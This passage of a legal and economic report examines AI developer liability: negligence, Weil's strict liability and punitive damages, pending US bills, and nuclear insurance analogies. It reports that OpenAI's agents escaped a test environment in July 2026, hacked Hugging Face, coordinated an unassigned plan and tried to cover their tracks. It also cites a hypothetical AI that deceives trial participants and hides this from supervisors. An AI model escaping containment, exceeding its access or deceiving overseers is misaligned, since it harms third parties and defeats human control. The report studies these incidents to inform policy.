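In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges. Other tugs had heard weather warnings by radio and taken shelter. Neither the *T.J. Hooper* nor its companion had a working receiver. The owner argued that tugs did not usually carry radios, and in fact only one tug line supplied them to its crews.

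In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held a tug owner liable for not providing working radios, even though most of the industry did not provide them either. He reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device, so courts must decide for themselves what care requires. Radios were cheap and reliable, and they gave a tug master warnings he could not otherwise get. The case technically concerned whether the tugs were seaworthy, but lawyers cite it for negligence in general.

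Under the decision, a follower that left out a leader's published filter cannot excuse the omission by showing that few other developers use it. One leader's example, like one tug line's, may be enough to show that the precaution was available and practical.

Publication also makes the precaution cheaper. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand suggested that a precaution is required when it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. The $150m safeguard in the worked example already meets that standard, and omitting it becomes harder to defend if a leader publishes a method that lets others build it for $20m. Published research on a danger also makes it harder for a follower to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. If a leader escapes liability for lacking a filter because nobody had yet invented it, a follower that releases a similar model six months later may still be liable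 for lacking one.

Negligence law also does not generally excuse a defendant for being poor. But because a poor follower has little to lose in court, Hand's reasoning will be most effective at spreading cheap precautions, such as installing tug radios or copying a published filter.

A firm's published safety rules can also be used against it. OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, the Model Spec, makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule that users cannot override, but gives less authority to its guidance against regulated medical advice, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Wan's parents cite this difference as evidence that OpenAI could have protected their daughter. "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed," their complaint states. No court has ruled on the argument. Plaintiffs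 suing a follower that had published no rulebook would not have similar text to cite.

### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Many legal scholars want to replace negligence for AI with strict liability, product liability or some other rule. Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who co-wrote the article by van der Merwe and colleagues, defends negligence as the main rule, with some changes.

His objection to strict liability, like that of van der Merwe and colleagues, is that developers do not collect all the benefits of AI. Suppose a model helps thousands of hospitals find flaws in their software, and also helps one criminal break into a bank. A developer that had to pay for the bank's loss might withhold the model or restrict its most useful abilities, and the hospitals would lose their protection. A court applying negligence can weigh the hospitals' benefit when it decides what care was reasonable.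 (Gabriel Weil, another law professor, argues for strict liability with punitive damages.)

The objection is weaker when a follower's model adds little to what people can already do. If the hospitals could use the leader's better-guarded model instead, the public would lose little when the follower withheld its own.

Ramakrishnan objects that product liability covers too little. It generally applies to things that a company sells or distributes commercially, so it would miss a model that causes harm while its developer is using it internally or after its weights are stolen. It would also miss many open-weight releases, which anyone can download for free. Negligence law can cover all of these cases because its general duty of care does not depend on a sale. Covering open weights matters particularly for followers, since a firm that wants to catch up quickly may give its weights away.

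Ramakrishnan worries that, even where a sale has taken place, product law would focus a jury on the wrong things. It emphasizes the finished product over the developer's procedures, and consumers over others the product might hurt, such as the business ruined by the worm, which was never the follower's customer.

He concedes that negligence law also has gaps. To help people such as the defrauded customer, he proposes that courts recognize a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. The developer would still be liable only if it had been careless.

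He would also make carelessness easier to prove. Suppose a chatbot urges a child to commit suicide. Ramakrishnan expects that the family could usually find enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury, and he cites the order in *Garcia* as early support. But finding the evidence costs money and adds uncertainty, which lowers the value of a settlement and may discourage the family from suing at all. Under his proposed *malfunction doctrine*, the chatbot's behavior would itself be enough to let a jury find the developer careless. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had taken reasonable care. (The European Union's new Product Liability Directive has a comparable presumption for obvious malfunctions.)

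Much depends on what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests several definitions: behavior that would be a crime or intentional wrong if a human did it, behavior that violates society's clear expectations of safety, or behavior that the developer did not intend. The last definition includes behavior that conflicts with intentions a developer would be negligent not to have, so a model's behavior can still count as a malfunction when a follower never decided what the model should refuse.

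The doctrine would help the worm's victim prove breach, because a person who knowingly wrote the worm for a criminal would probably have committed a crime. The victim would still have to trace the worm to the follower's model.

### Whether liability discourages the search for risks

Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects counterproductive, because it discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. He does not think any change to the liability rules could adequately solve this problem. Society depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do, so their silence could do great harm.

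Suppose that, in the worked example, the leader does not know whether its model has a dangerous ability and can find out only by running a test that costs almost nothing. If the ability exists, the risks and costs are the same as before. A leader that finds the ability and releases the model without the safeguard has created the evidence against itself and can expect to pay $400m in damages, so it will buy the safeguard for $150m. A leader that never runs the test will pay damages only if a court decides that it should have run it. If the chance of that is 30%, its expected damages are $120m, which is $30m less than the safeguard would cost.

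Negligence law partly addresses this problem, because a developer can be liable for dangers that it should have discovered. Testing becomes the cheaper choice for the leader once it sees more than a 37.5% chance that a court would fault it for not testing. The follower is harder to persuade, because it will not buy the $150m safeguard whatever the test shows. A bad result could therefore only raise its expected damages, from $12m to $40m if the chance of being faulted for not testing is again 30%.

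Strict liability does better on this point. A leader that released the dangerous model would expect to pay $400m whether or not it had tested, so it would want to know about the danger. The follower would expect to pay $40m either way, and the test might at least lead it to buy the $10m filter. But strict liability gives neither firm a reason to publish what it finds. A published result could still help victims trace their losses to the model and support a claim for punitive damages. Ramakrishnan's conclusion is therefore more convincing for disclosure than for investigation.

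Developers do publish some alarming findings. Ramakrishnan himself mentions that OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and that Anthropic delayed the release of a powerful model because of its hacking abilities. He suggests that exposure to lawsuits may be one reason the industry takes such risks seriously. These examples show that fear of liability does not silence developers completely, but they are not evidence about the tests that developers decided not to run.

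Before a trial, each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Discovery can expose a danger that a company knew about and did not disclose, but it cannot produce the results of a test that nobody ran. A company that expects discovery may also put less in writing.

Most cases settle, so the public may never see what discovery uncovers. Wilkins, in *Google Settles With Families Who Say It Killed Their Teen Children*, thinks Google and Character.AI probably settled partly to keep their internal records out of court, but he offers no evidence. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reports that during Character.AI's bankruptcy, a coalition of 42 attorneys general complained that bidders for the company had received information about its safety failures that the court had not.

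American law already gives firms some protection when they fix a product after an accident. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot use the fix, such as a new filter on an AI model, to prove that the defendant was negligent. The rule does not exclude evidence that the company tested its model before the accident and found the danger.

A law requiring the test would remove most of the leader's reason to avoid it, because skipping the test would count heavily against the leader in court. For the follower, the law would also need a large enough fine or the power to stop a release.

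A developer that is required to test might still use weak prompts, stop early or describe the results vaguely, especially if it expects a plaintiff's lawyer to read them. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or credibly neutral outside experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate their risks properly.

Lawmakers could also restrict the use of test results in court. In aviation, Congress has similarly barred litigants in damages suits from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence, although they can prove the underlying facts in other ways. A comparable rule for AI would give developers less reason to test badly, but it would also deprive some victims of the best evidence available to them.

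## Strict liability, punitive damages and the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

Under negligence law, a developer pays only if it was careless, and only for harm that has already happened. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes that developers of advanced AI pay for the harm their systems cause even if they were careful, and that after a near miss they also pay for the catastrophe they risked.

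### Paying for a catastrophe that did not happen

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares AI developers to people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger, who are already strictly liable for the harm they cause. Courts could treat training and releasing unpredictable AI systems as abnormally dangerous too, or a legislature could tell them to. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he gives his main reason for strict liability, which is that victims would struggle to prove carelessness, partly because current law does not treat declining to build or deploy a system as a reasonable precaution.

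Strict liability alone would not cover the worst outcomes. Nobody can sue after human extinction, or after a disaster that stops the courts from working. Some lesser disasters would cost more than the developer and its insurers could pay. Weil told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that liability policies tend to pay at most around $10bn, although his own paper assumed a limit of $1tn. He would start with a low limit and let a developer raise it by proving that it could buy more cover. Ordinary damages would deal with harms below the limit, and punitive damages with the risk of harms above it.

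Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes punitive damages in cases where a danger that could cause a catastrophe has done limited damage, because no court could collect for the catastrophe itself. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1tn, which is an expected cost of $2bn. Divided among the participants, that would give each of them $20m in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

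Such an award would be 200 times the compensation, and Weil acknowledges that current law is an obstacle. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could seldom prove after an AI accident. A legislature could drop that requirement, but it could not override the constitutional limit on the ratio of punitive damages to compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court warned that few awards significantly above nine times the compensation would be valid.

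Weil finds no precedent for calculating punitive damages from a risk that never materialized. The nearest case is perhaps *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10m in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused a much larger loss. TXO had acted in bad faith, whereas Weil's rule would also cover developers that had tried to be careful.

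### How the formula works

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a general formula for one plaintiff's punitive award:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm for which no court could collect damages, which is $2bn in the clinical trial. CP is the plaintiff's compensation. CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct, so CP/CT is the plaintiff's share of that harm.

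E stands for *elasticity*, a measure of how closely an injury is tied to the catastrophe. If the precautions that would halve the plaintiff's expected injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, the plaintiff's elasticity, EP, is 1. If they would cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

Suppose half of the $10m in harm fell on deceived participants, with an elasticity of 1, and half on people whose records the system had misfiled, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.6. A participant who lost $100,000 would receive about $33m in punitive damages, while someone with the same loss from a misfiled record would receive about $7m. The developer would still pay $2bn in total.

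Because CT is an expected value, an award of $20m per participant is right only if the injuries were certain to happen. If they had a one-in-ten chance of happening, the expected compensable harm was $1m, and the formula gives each participant $200m. Nine times out of ten the developer would pay nothing, so it has to pay $20bn the tenth time for its payments to average $2bn. Weil suggests that jurors could estimate the harm the system has actually done, since the developer would presumably withdraw it after the failure. That harm is easier to measure, but using it in this example would make the developer's average payment a tenth of what it should be.

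Awards large enough to correct for this may exceed what a firm can pay. In the worked example, the follower's model has a 2% chance of causing $20bn of harm, so N is $400m. The $150m safeguard would cut N to $100m. Suppose the same flaw can also cause a near miss, and the safeguard makes that three-quarters less likely too. The table shows what the follower would save by buying the safeguard, leaving out ordinary damages.

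| Chance of a near miss without the safeguard | Punitive award the formula requires | Most the follower can pay | Follower saves by buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2bn | $2bn | $300m |
| 10% | $4bn | $2bn | $150m |
| 5% | $8bn | $2bn | $75m |

The follower buys the $150m safeguard only if the chance of a near miss is above 10%. Weil's rule would therefore make a poor firm careful only about dangers that often cause small accidents. The leader doesn't need this rule, because ordinary strict liability already makes it buy the safeguard.

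### Precautions that remove only the warning

Weil's rule depends on a link between the small accident and the large one. In a comment under his post, he wrote that punitive damages should be available only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the small harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. In the clinical trial, the developer might train the system not to deceive people, which would also make a worse deception less likely. But the developer might find it cheaper to stop using the system to recruit volunteers. No more participants would be hurt, but the system would be just as likely to deceive its supervisors about something more important.

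Weil recognizes that liability could lead firms to eliminate the warning signs "without doing very much to mitigate the catastrophic risk". His formula partly protects against this. If a developer reduces CT and leaves N unchanged, each remaining near miss leads to a larger award, so the developer's expected punitive damages stay the same unless it eliminates near misses altogether.

The protection fails for a firm that cannot pay the larger award. Suppose that a $5m patch cuts the chance of a near miss from 20% to 5% but leaves the chance of the $20bn accident at 2%. The correct award rises from $2bn to $8bn. A rich firm would expect to pay $400m with or without the patch. The follower can pay at most $2bn, so the patch cuts its expected payment from $400m to $100m. After paying for the patch, it gains $295m without making the accident any less likely.

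The elasticity terms do not prevent this, because they divide the award among the plaintiffs but the expected total is always N. If every plaintiff's injury had an elasticity of 0.1, EP/EA would equal 1 for all of them and the developer would owe the same amount as before. To enforce Weil's condition, a court would have to apply it separately, before the jury used the formula.

### Weil's exchange with van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung

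In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues argued that tort law should play an "important, albeit subsidiary, role", as a stopgap until legislatures regulate frontier AI and as a supplement to regulation after that. Weil replied in August that liability should be the center of AI governance, with other policies filling the gaps.

Weil disagrees most with van der Merwe and colleagues about harms too large for a firm to pay for. They would leave these harms to regulation. Weil agrees that ordinary damages cannot deter them, but proposes punitive damages after near misses. He concedes that this fails if disasters are likely to come without warning, because a developer that expects no near misses also expects no punitive damages and may rationally take too much risk.

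Weil doubts that warnings will be rare, though he has no estimate of how common they will be. He is also unsure whether any politically realistic policy would do much about dangers that give no warning. For those dangers, van der Merwe and colleagues have the better argument, at least when a regulator knows of a useful safeguard, because the $240m fine in the worked example influences the follower's incentives even if the model never causes any accident.

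Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that judges and juries have the expertise to decide whether a developer took reasonable care. Under Weil's rule, they would not have to decide that, but they would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not occur, which is harder. Weil proposes that specialists list the ways in which the system could cause a catastrophe. For each, they would estimate the chance that the system was capable of it and, if so, the chance that it would do it. The sum of the expected harms would be a minimum figure for N, because no list would be complete. The jury would have to judge the risk as it looked when the developer made its decision.

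Weil expects the two sides to bring experts who disagree. If one puts the chance of a $1tn catastrophe at 0.2% and the other at 0.02%, the award would be $2bn or $200m, and the jury has little evidence to choose between them. He thinks this is tolerable because developers respond to the award they expect, so errors matter little unless juries lean consistently one way. That holds for a rich firm, but a poor firm benefits from every award that is too low and cannot pay the excess when one is too high, so even unbiased errors weaken its incentive to take care.

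He also points out that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk. Regulators have to make their estimate early, whereas a jury has seen the system fail. But a regulator can often use a rougher estimate. To justify requiring the $150m safeguard, it needs to know only that the safeguard prevents more than $150m of expected harm, while the jury needs a figure for N itself.

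Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could stop firms from avoiding evidence of danger by requiring them to investigate and document their risks, by counting such work as evidence of care, or by using strict liability for some risks. Weil's plan includes strict liability, but his punitive damages partly restore the incentive to avoid such evidence. The award depends on N, which in turn depends on what the developer knew or should have known when it made its decision. An alarming test result could raise the award, so a firm might prefer not to have one.

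Weil accepts that courts may change the law too slowly. He wants legislatures to announce strict liability and punitive damages in advance, because developers act on what they expect to pay. For firms that underestimate their own risks, he would require liability insurance, and more of it for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not get insurance or raise enough capital to cover itself could not release the model. Weil calls this "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation. It brings him closer to van der Merwe and colleagues, since a firm would need someone's approval before release. It would also probably do more than punitive damages to change the behavior of a follower with little money.

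Weil argues that regulation is good at making firms adopt established safety practices but bad at making them look for new ones. A firm that must pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for them. He would add prizes, subsidies and government funding for safety research that also helps a firm's rivals.

Liability also cannot deal with every effect one developer has on another. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese laboratories learn from them and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that hurts someone. No court would plausibly hold Meta liable for that injury. An American harmed by a foreign follower's system may also be unable to enforce a judgment abroad. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries would enforce each other's tort judgments, but doubts that it is practical.

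### The Hugging Face breach as a near miss

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code for other developers. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

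Van der Merwe and colleagues had described a similar accident two years earlier. In their example, researchers test a model by asking it to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. They thought the developer could plausibly be liable for negligence. Their article will make it somewhat harder for a developer to argue that nobody could have foreseen such an escape.

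**The compensable harm.** Hugging Face's loss was presumably mostly the cost of investigating the breach and securing its systems. Neither company appears to have published a figure. Negligence law gives limited protection against purely financial loss, so laws against hacking may offer a better claim. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim sue over a loss of at least $5,000. But hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agents were doing.

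Strict liability would avoid the question of intent. The rule on abnormally dangerous activities also fits the breach better than it would fit an accident with a released model, because OpenAI was still running these agents itself.

The agents might instead have disrupted a hospital or a bank. They worked together on a plan that no person had given them, and California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that they tried to cover their tracks. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though most of those incidents may not have involved an attack on anyone.

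Weil wants to reach cases like this one, where a small loss points to a much larger danger. If a jury found that the test had carried a 0.1% chance of a $100bn disaster, N would be $100m, rising to $1bn for a 1% chance. There is no agreed way to choose between those figures.

Weil's condition holds for some precautions but not others. Better isolation and closer monitoring of tests would make both small and large escapes less likely. A developer could also avoid further breaches by ending its hacking tests, but it would then know less about what its models could do after release.

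Weil's plan depends on an injured party being willing to sue. Hugging Face indicated that it would not take legal action, and in September Nvidia announced an agreement to buy it. Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI, so it may have its own commercial reasons to avoid a lawsuit. The prospect of $100m or more in punitive damages would make suing more attractive.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on September 29. Its central argument is that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). As far as LASST knows, no AI agent has hacked LASST itself. It bases its right to sue on the staff time and resources it spent dealing with the incident, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. LASST wants a court order against further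 unauthorized access, which would not compensate anyone for the breach.

LASST relies partly on a California law, in effect since January 2026, that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The law removes one defense but does not make developers strictly liable. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

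State attorneys general can sue without having suffered a loss themselves. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and for creating a *public nuisance*, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a community. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The company replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

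Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, though the court could count violations differently. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. The court order he seeks may be the most useful remedy for safety. It would require OpenAI to monitor its agents and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Such an order would work much like an ex ante mandate, but it would apply to only one company and only after a breach.

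No settlement or ruling on liability appears to have been reported in any of these suits by December 2026. OpenAI had already strengthened its controls, slowed development and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards. Fear of damages could explain these steps, but so could bad publicity and pressure from governments.

**Duties triggered by release.** A duty that began only with public release would not have covered the model mainly responsible for the breach, which OpenAI used only internally. The other model in the test had been released, but a rule about the public version might not govern how OpenAI tested it internally. A mandate to test for hacking ability before release would require the kind of testing during which this breach occurred. LASST alleges that OpenAI disabled safety filters for the test and then failed to supervise the agents carefully. Testers often remove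 filters to see the worst a model can do, which makes isolation and supervision more important. To prevent such breaches, a mandate would have to apply during development and set standards for the tests themselves.

OpenAI was a leader in the field, so followers' free-riding cannot explain this breach. Bonta notes that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic and Google reported similar incidents of unauthorized access during their own tests. A rule aimed only at poor or late developers would have missed all these cases. Leaders also tend to reach new dangers first, before anyone has published a safeguard. OpenAI has since published technical reports on the breach, and those reports could count against a follower that repeats the mistake.

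### Bills that would widen developers' liability

On September 30, 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, argued for developer liability at a Senate hearing on the breach. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that legislators had written hacking laws for human offenders, and that the need to prove intent could limit those laws. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

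The next day, Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which does not go that far. According to MeriTalk, the bill sets separate standards for operators, who run AI agents, and developers, who build them. An operator would be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known serious risk, so it is harder to prove than carelessness. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it failed to provide reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack.

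The developer's standard is close to negligence and stricter than the one Hawley had previewed. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him as saying that companies would be liable when they "design the agents in a reckless fashion".

A follower that never tests its model could deny recklessness because it did not know of the danger. It would have more trouble denying that it had "reason to know" once other developers had reported that comparable models could hack. In the July breach, OpenAI was both developer and operator. It was measuring the agents' hacking ability, so it could hardly deny that it had reason to know of that ability. The dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable.

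The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, covers more kinds of harm. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* lists four grounds for suing a developer: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability. Again, only part of the scheme is strict. To prove defective design, a plaintiff would have to show that a reasonable alternative was feasible. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which opposes the bill, quotes a passage that makes developers liable for "failure to exercise reasonable care". If a leading developer had published a filter, a plaintiff could cite it as the reasonable alternative in a suit against a follower that left it out.

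The AI LEAD Act also deals with developers that cannot pay. A plaintiff could sue a deployer, a business that uses the AI system, for substantially modifying or deliberately misusing the system. A deployer with no independent liability could ask the court to dismiss it from the case if the developer was solvent and within the court's reach, so businesses would have some reason to avoid models from developers that might go bankrupt. The bill text on the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* page also requires foreign providers to register, which might help American victims sue followers abroad.

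The bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm, so Hugging Face could in principle still use it. But the main model in the breach was an internal one that OpenAI had not sold, so the claim might fall into the gap in product liability that Ramakrishnan describes.

In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft of the Trump America AI Act. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), it would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers. It would cover financial harm as well as injury and property damage, which would help a victim in Hugging Face's position. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", the plaintiff would not have to show that a better one existed. That could matter when a new model creates a danger that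 nobody has yet developed a safeguard against.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of her CLAIM Act on October 7. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties, such as the business ruined by the worm, to sue AI developers. A third party might still have to prove that the developer was careless, which strict liability would not require.

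| Proposal | Standard for developers | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Reasonable safeguards, if the developer knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack | Announced October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | A mixture of reasonable care, product defect and strict liability | Introduced September 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act | Negligence, strict liability and warranty | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
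| CLAIM Act | Clearer liability and easier suits by third parties | Discussion draft, October 2026 |

Developers can try to influence these bills before any court applies them. Around the time of the hearing, OpenAI said it had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. Hawley objects to letting AI companies help write the rules. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, and other proposals in Congress would narrow developers' liability.

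None of the four proposals appears to have become law by December 2026. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported in mid-October that Congress had not yet passed any federal AI law and would not meet again until after the November elections. In early November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described several competing proposals. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

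## Compulsory cover in nuclear power and oil drilling

A wider right to sue is of little use against a company that cannot pay. Congress faced this problem in the 1950s, when it wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants. A bad accident could cost more than any electric utility owned, and utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to hold liability cover and limited what they could owe. Texas later imposed a much smaller requirement on oil and gas producers, many of which had as little to lose as the follower in the worked example.

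### Who pays after a nuclear accident

The owner of each American reactor site must buy $500m of liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of private insurance companies. In 2025 a site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1m. Both figures come from the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025) by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the reactors.

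If an accident does more than $500m of damage to the public, every operator in the country contributes, up to about $158m for each of its reactors. With 95 reactors, this shared layer adds about $15bn. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the law divides the bill equally among all reactors of 100 megawatts or more. The operator that caused the accident therefore pays no more per reactor than anyone else. Operators pay nothing into the shared layer until an accident happens, and then pay in annual instalments. According to the American Nuclear Society, the maximum contribution rises with inflation every five years.

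If a court finds that claims may exceed both layers, each operator owes up to 5% more, or about $7.9m per reactor. That brings the total to about $16.3bn, which is the limit of the operators' liability. Congress has committed to considering further relief but has not promised to pay every claim.

The table applies these rules to accidents of four sizes. The largest would cost as much as Hurricane Katrina.

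| Damage to the public | Private insurance pays | Operators pay together | Operators pay per reactor | Left to victims or Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300m | $300m | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| $10bn | $500m | $9.5bn | $100m | nothing |
| $20bn | $500m | $15.8bn | $166m | $3.7bn |
| $125bn | $500m | $15.8bn | $166m | $108.7bn |

After the $20bn accident, the insurers would first pay evacuated families' living expenses. Before total payments passed 15% of the available funds, a federal court would have to approve a plan for which claims to pay first. An operator with 20 reactors would owe about $3.3bn, at a time when the public might be demanding that it shut some of them down. In the U.S. *Senate Hearing 107-666*, held when total cover was only about $9bn, a speaker asked how the government could make sure operators would have the money.

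The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania cost insurers about $71m in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140m of private cover then available. Insurers had money ready by the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. They also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. Contested claims took much longer to resolve, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

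### The cap as a subsidy

Suppose the worked example's figures applied to a company with one reactor, though real reactors are far safer. A $150m safeguard would cut the chance of a $20bn accident from 2% to 0.5%. The company would owe at most $166m to the shared layer, so the safeguard would lower its expected contribution by about $2.5m. If American Nuclear Insurers passed on all of its own expected savings through a lower premium, the company would save another $7.5m. The company would not spend $150m to save about $10m. Under ordinary strict liability, with no cap and no sharing, any company with more than $10bn in assets would buy the safeguard.

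The cap is also a subsidy, because operators pay no premium for the losses above it. A precaution that turned a $125bn accident into a $20bn accident would spare the public $105bn and save the operators nothing in damages. The subsidy makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is. Congress may have intended this in 1957, when it wanted to start a nuclear power industry. Congress has since extended the Act to the end of 2065.

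Trout (2024) defends a liability cap for AI developers in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. He argues that a firm's assets already limit what it can pay, so a cap set well above those assets, together with compulsory insurance, would improve on ordinary liability. He is right that victims would have more money to claim. But a firm's incentive to take care depends on its share of the bill, and under Price-Anderson a company with one reactor pays about 1%. A cap would weaken this incentive less if the responsible firm had to pay first, or if insurers charged careless firms much more.

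American Nuclear Insurers varies its premiums by inspecting each site and adding a surcharge for poor engineering. Trout cites evidence that its ratings broadly agree with the NRC's reports. He also describes a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected about one serious accident in every 400 years of running a reactor. The latest government-commissioned estimate at the time was one in every 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. Insurers can evidently judge this risk, but after inflation they offer little more cover than they did in 1957.

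Nuclear operators have other reasons to be careful, since a meltdown destroys their own reactor and they may lose their licence. An AI developer lacks the first of these reasons, because it would still have its model after the model helped a criminal release a virus.

### How operators came to watch one another

In the example above, the safeguard saves the insurer and all the operators together about $244m, so the industry should want the company to install it. But another company with one reactor would save only $2.5m, which is hardly worth inspecting somebody else's plant for, so operators need a joint body to carry out inspections for them.

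Nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident. The accident damaged the whole industry's reputation, and the political reaction hurt profits and slowed expansion even for companies that had run their plants well. Joseph Rees called his 1996 history of the period *Hostages of Each Other*. INPO inspects plants, does safety research, collects good practices and gives each operator a report card. Members can use what the others have learned, but they must let inspectors check whether they do.

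INPO works closely with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a *mutual* (an insurer owned by its policyholders). NEIL pays for damage to the operators' own plants, which Price-Anderson does not cover. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring such insurance, now at least $1.06bn per site, because it feared operators could not afford to clean up after an accident. NEIL is currently the only company that provides it. Trout explains that NEIL insures only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections to set premiums. An operator that neglects its plant can therefore expect to pay more, and one that left INPO would lose insurance that federal rules require it to have.

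Price-Anderson's shared layer probably did little to make nuclear operators police themselves. Congress added it in 1975, but the operators did not set up a mutual or an effective system of self-policing until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Private insurance covered the claims from that accident, so no operator had to pay through the shared layer. Trout suggests that operators found it easy to ignore a bill that would arrive only after a disaster, and that they behaved differently once they were paying premiums in advance. Bad publicity and the threat of tougher rules must have mattered too.

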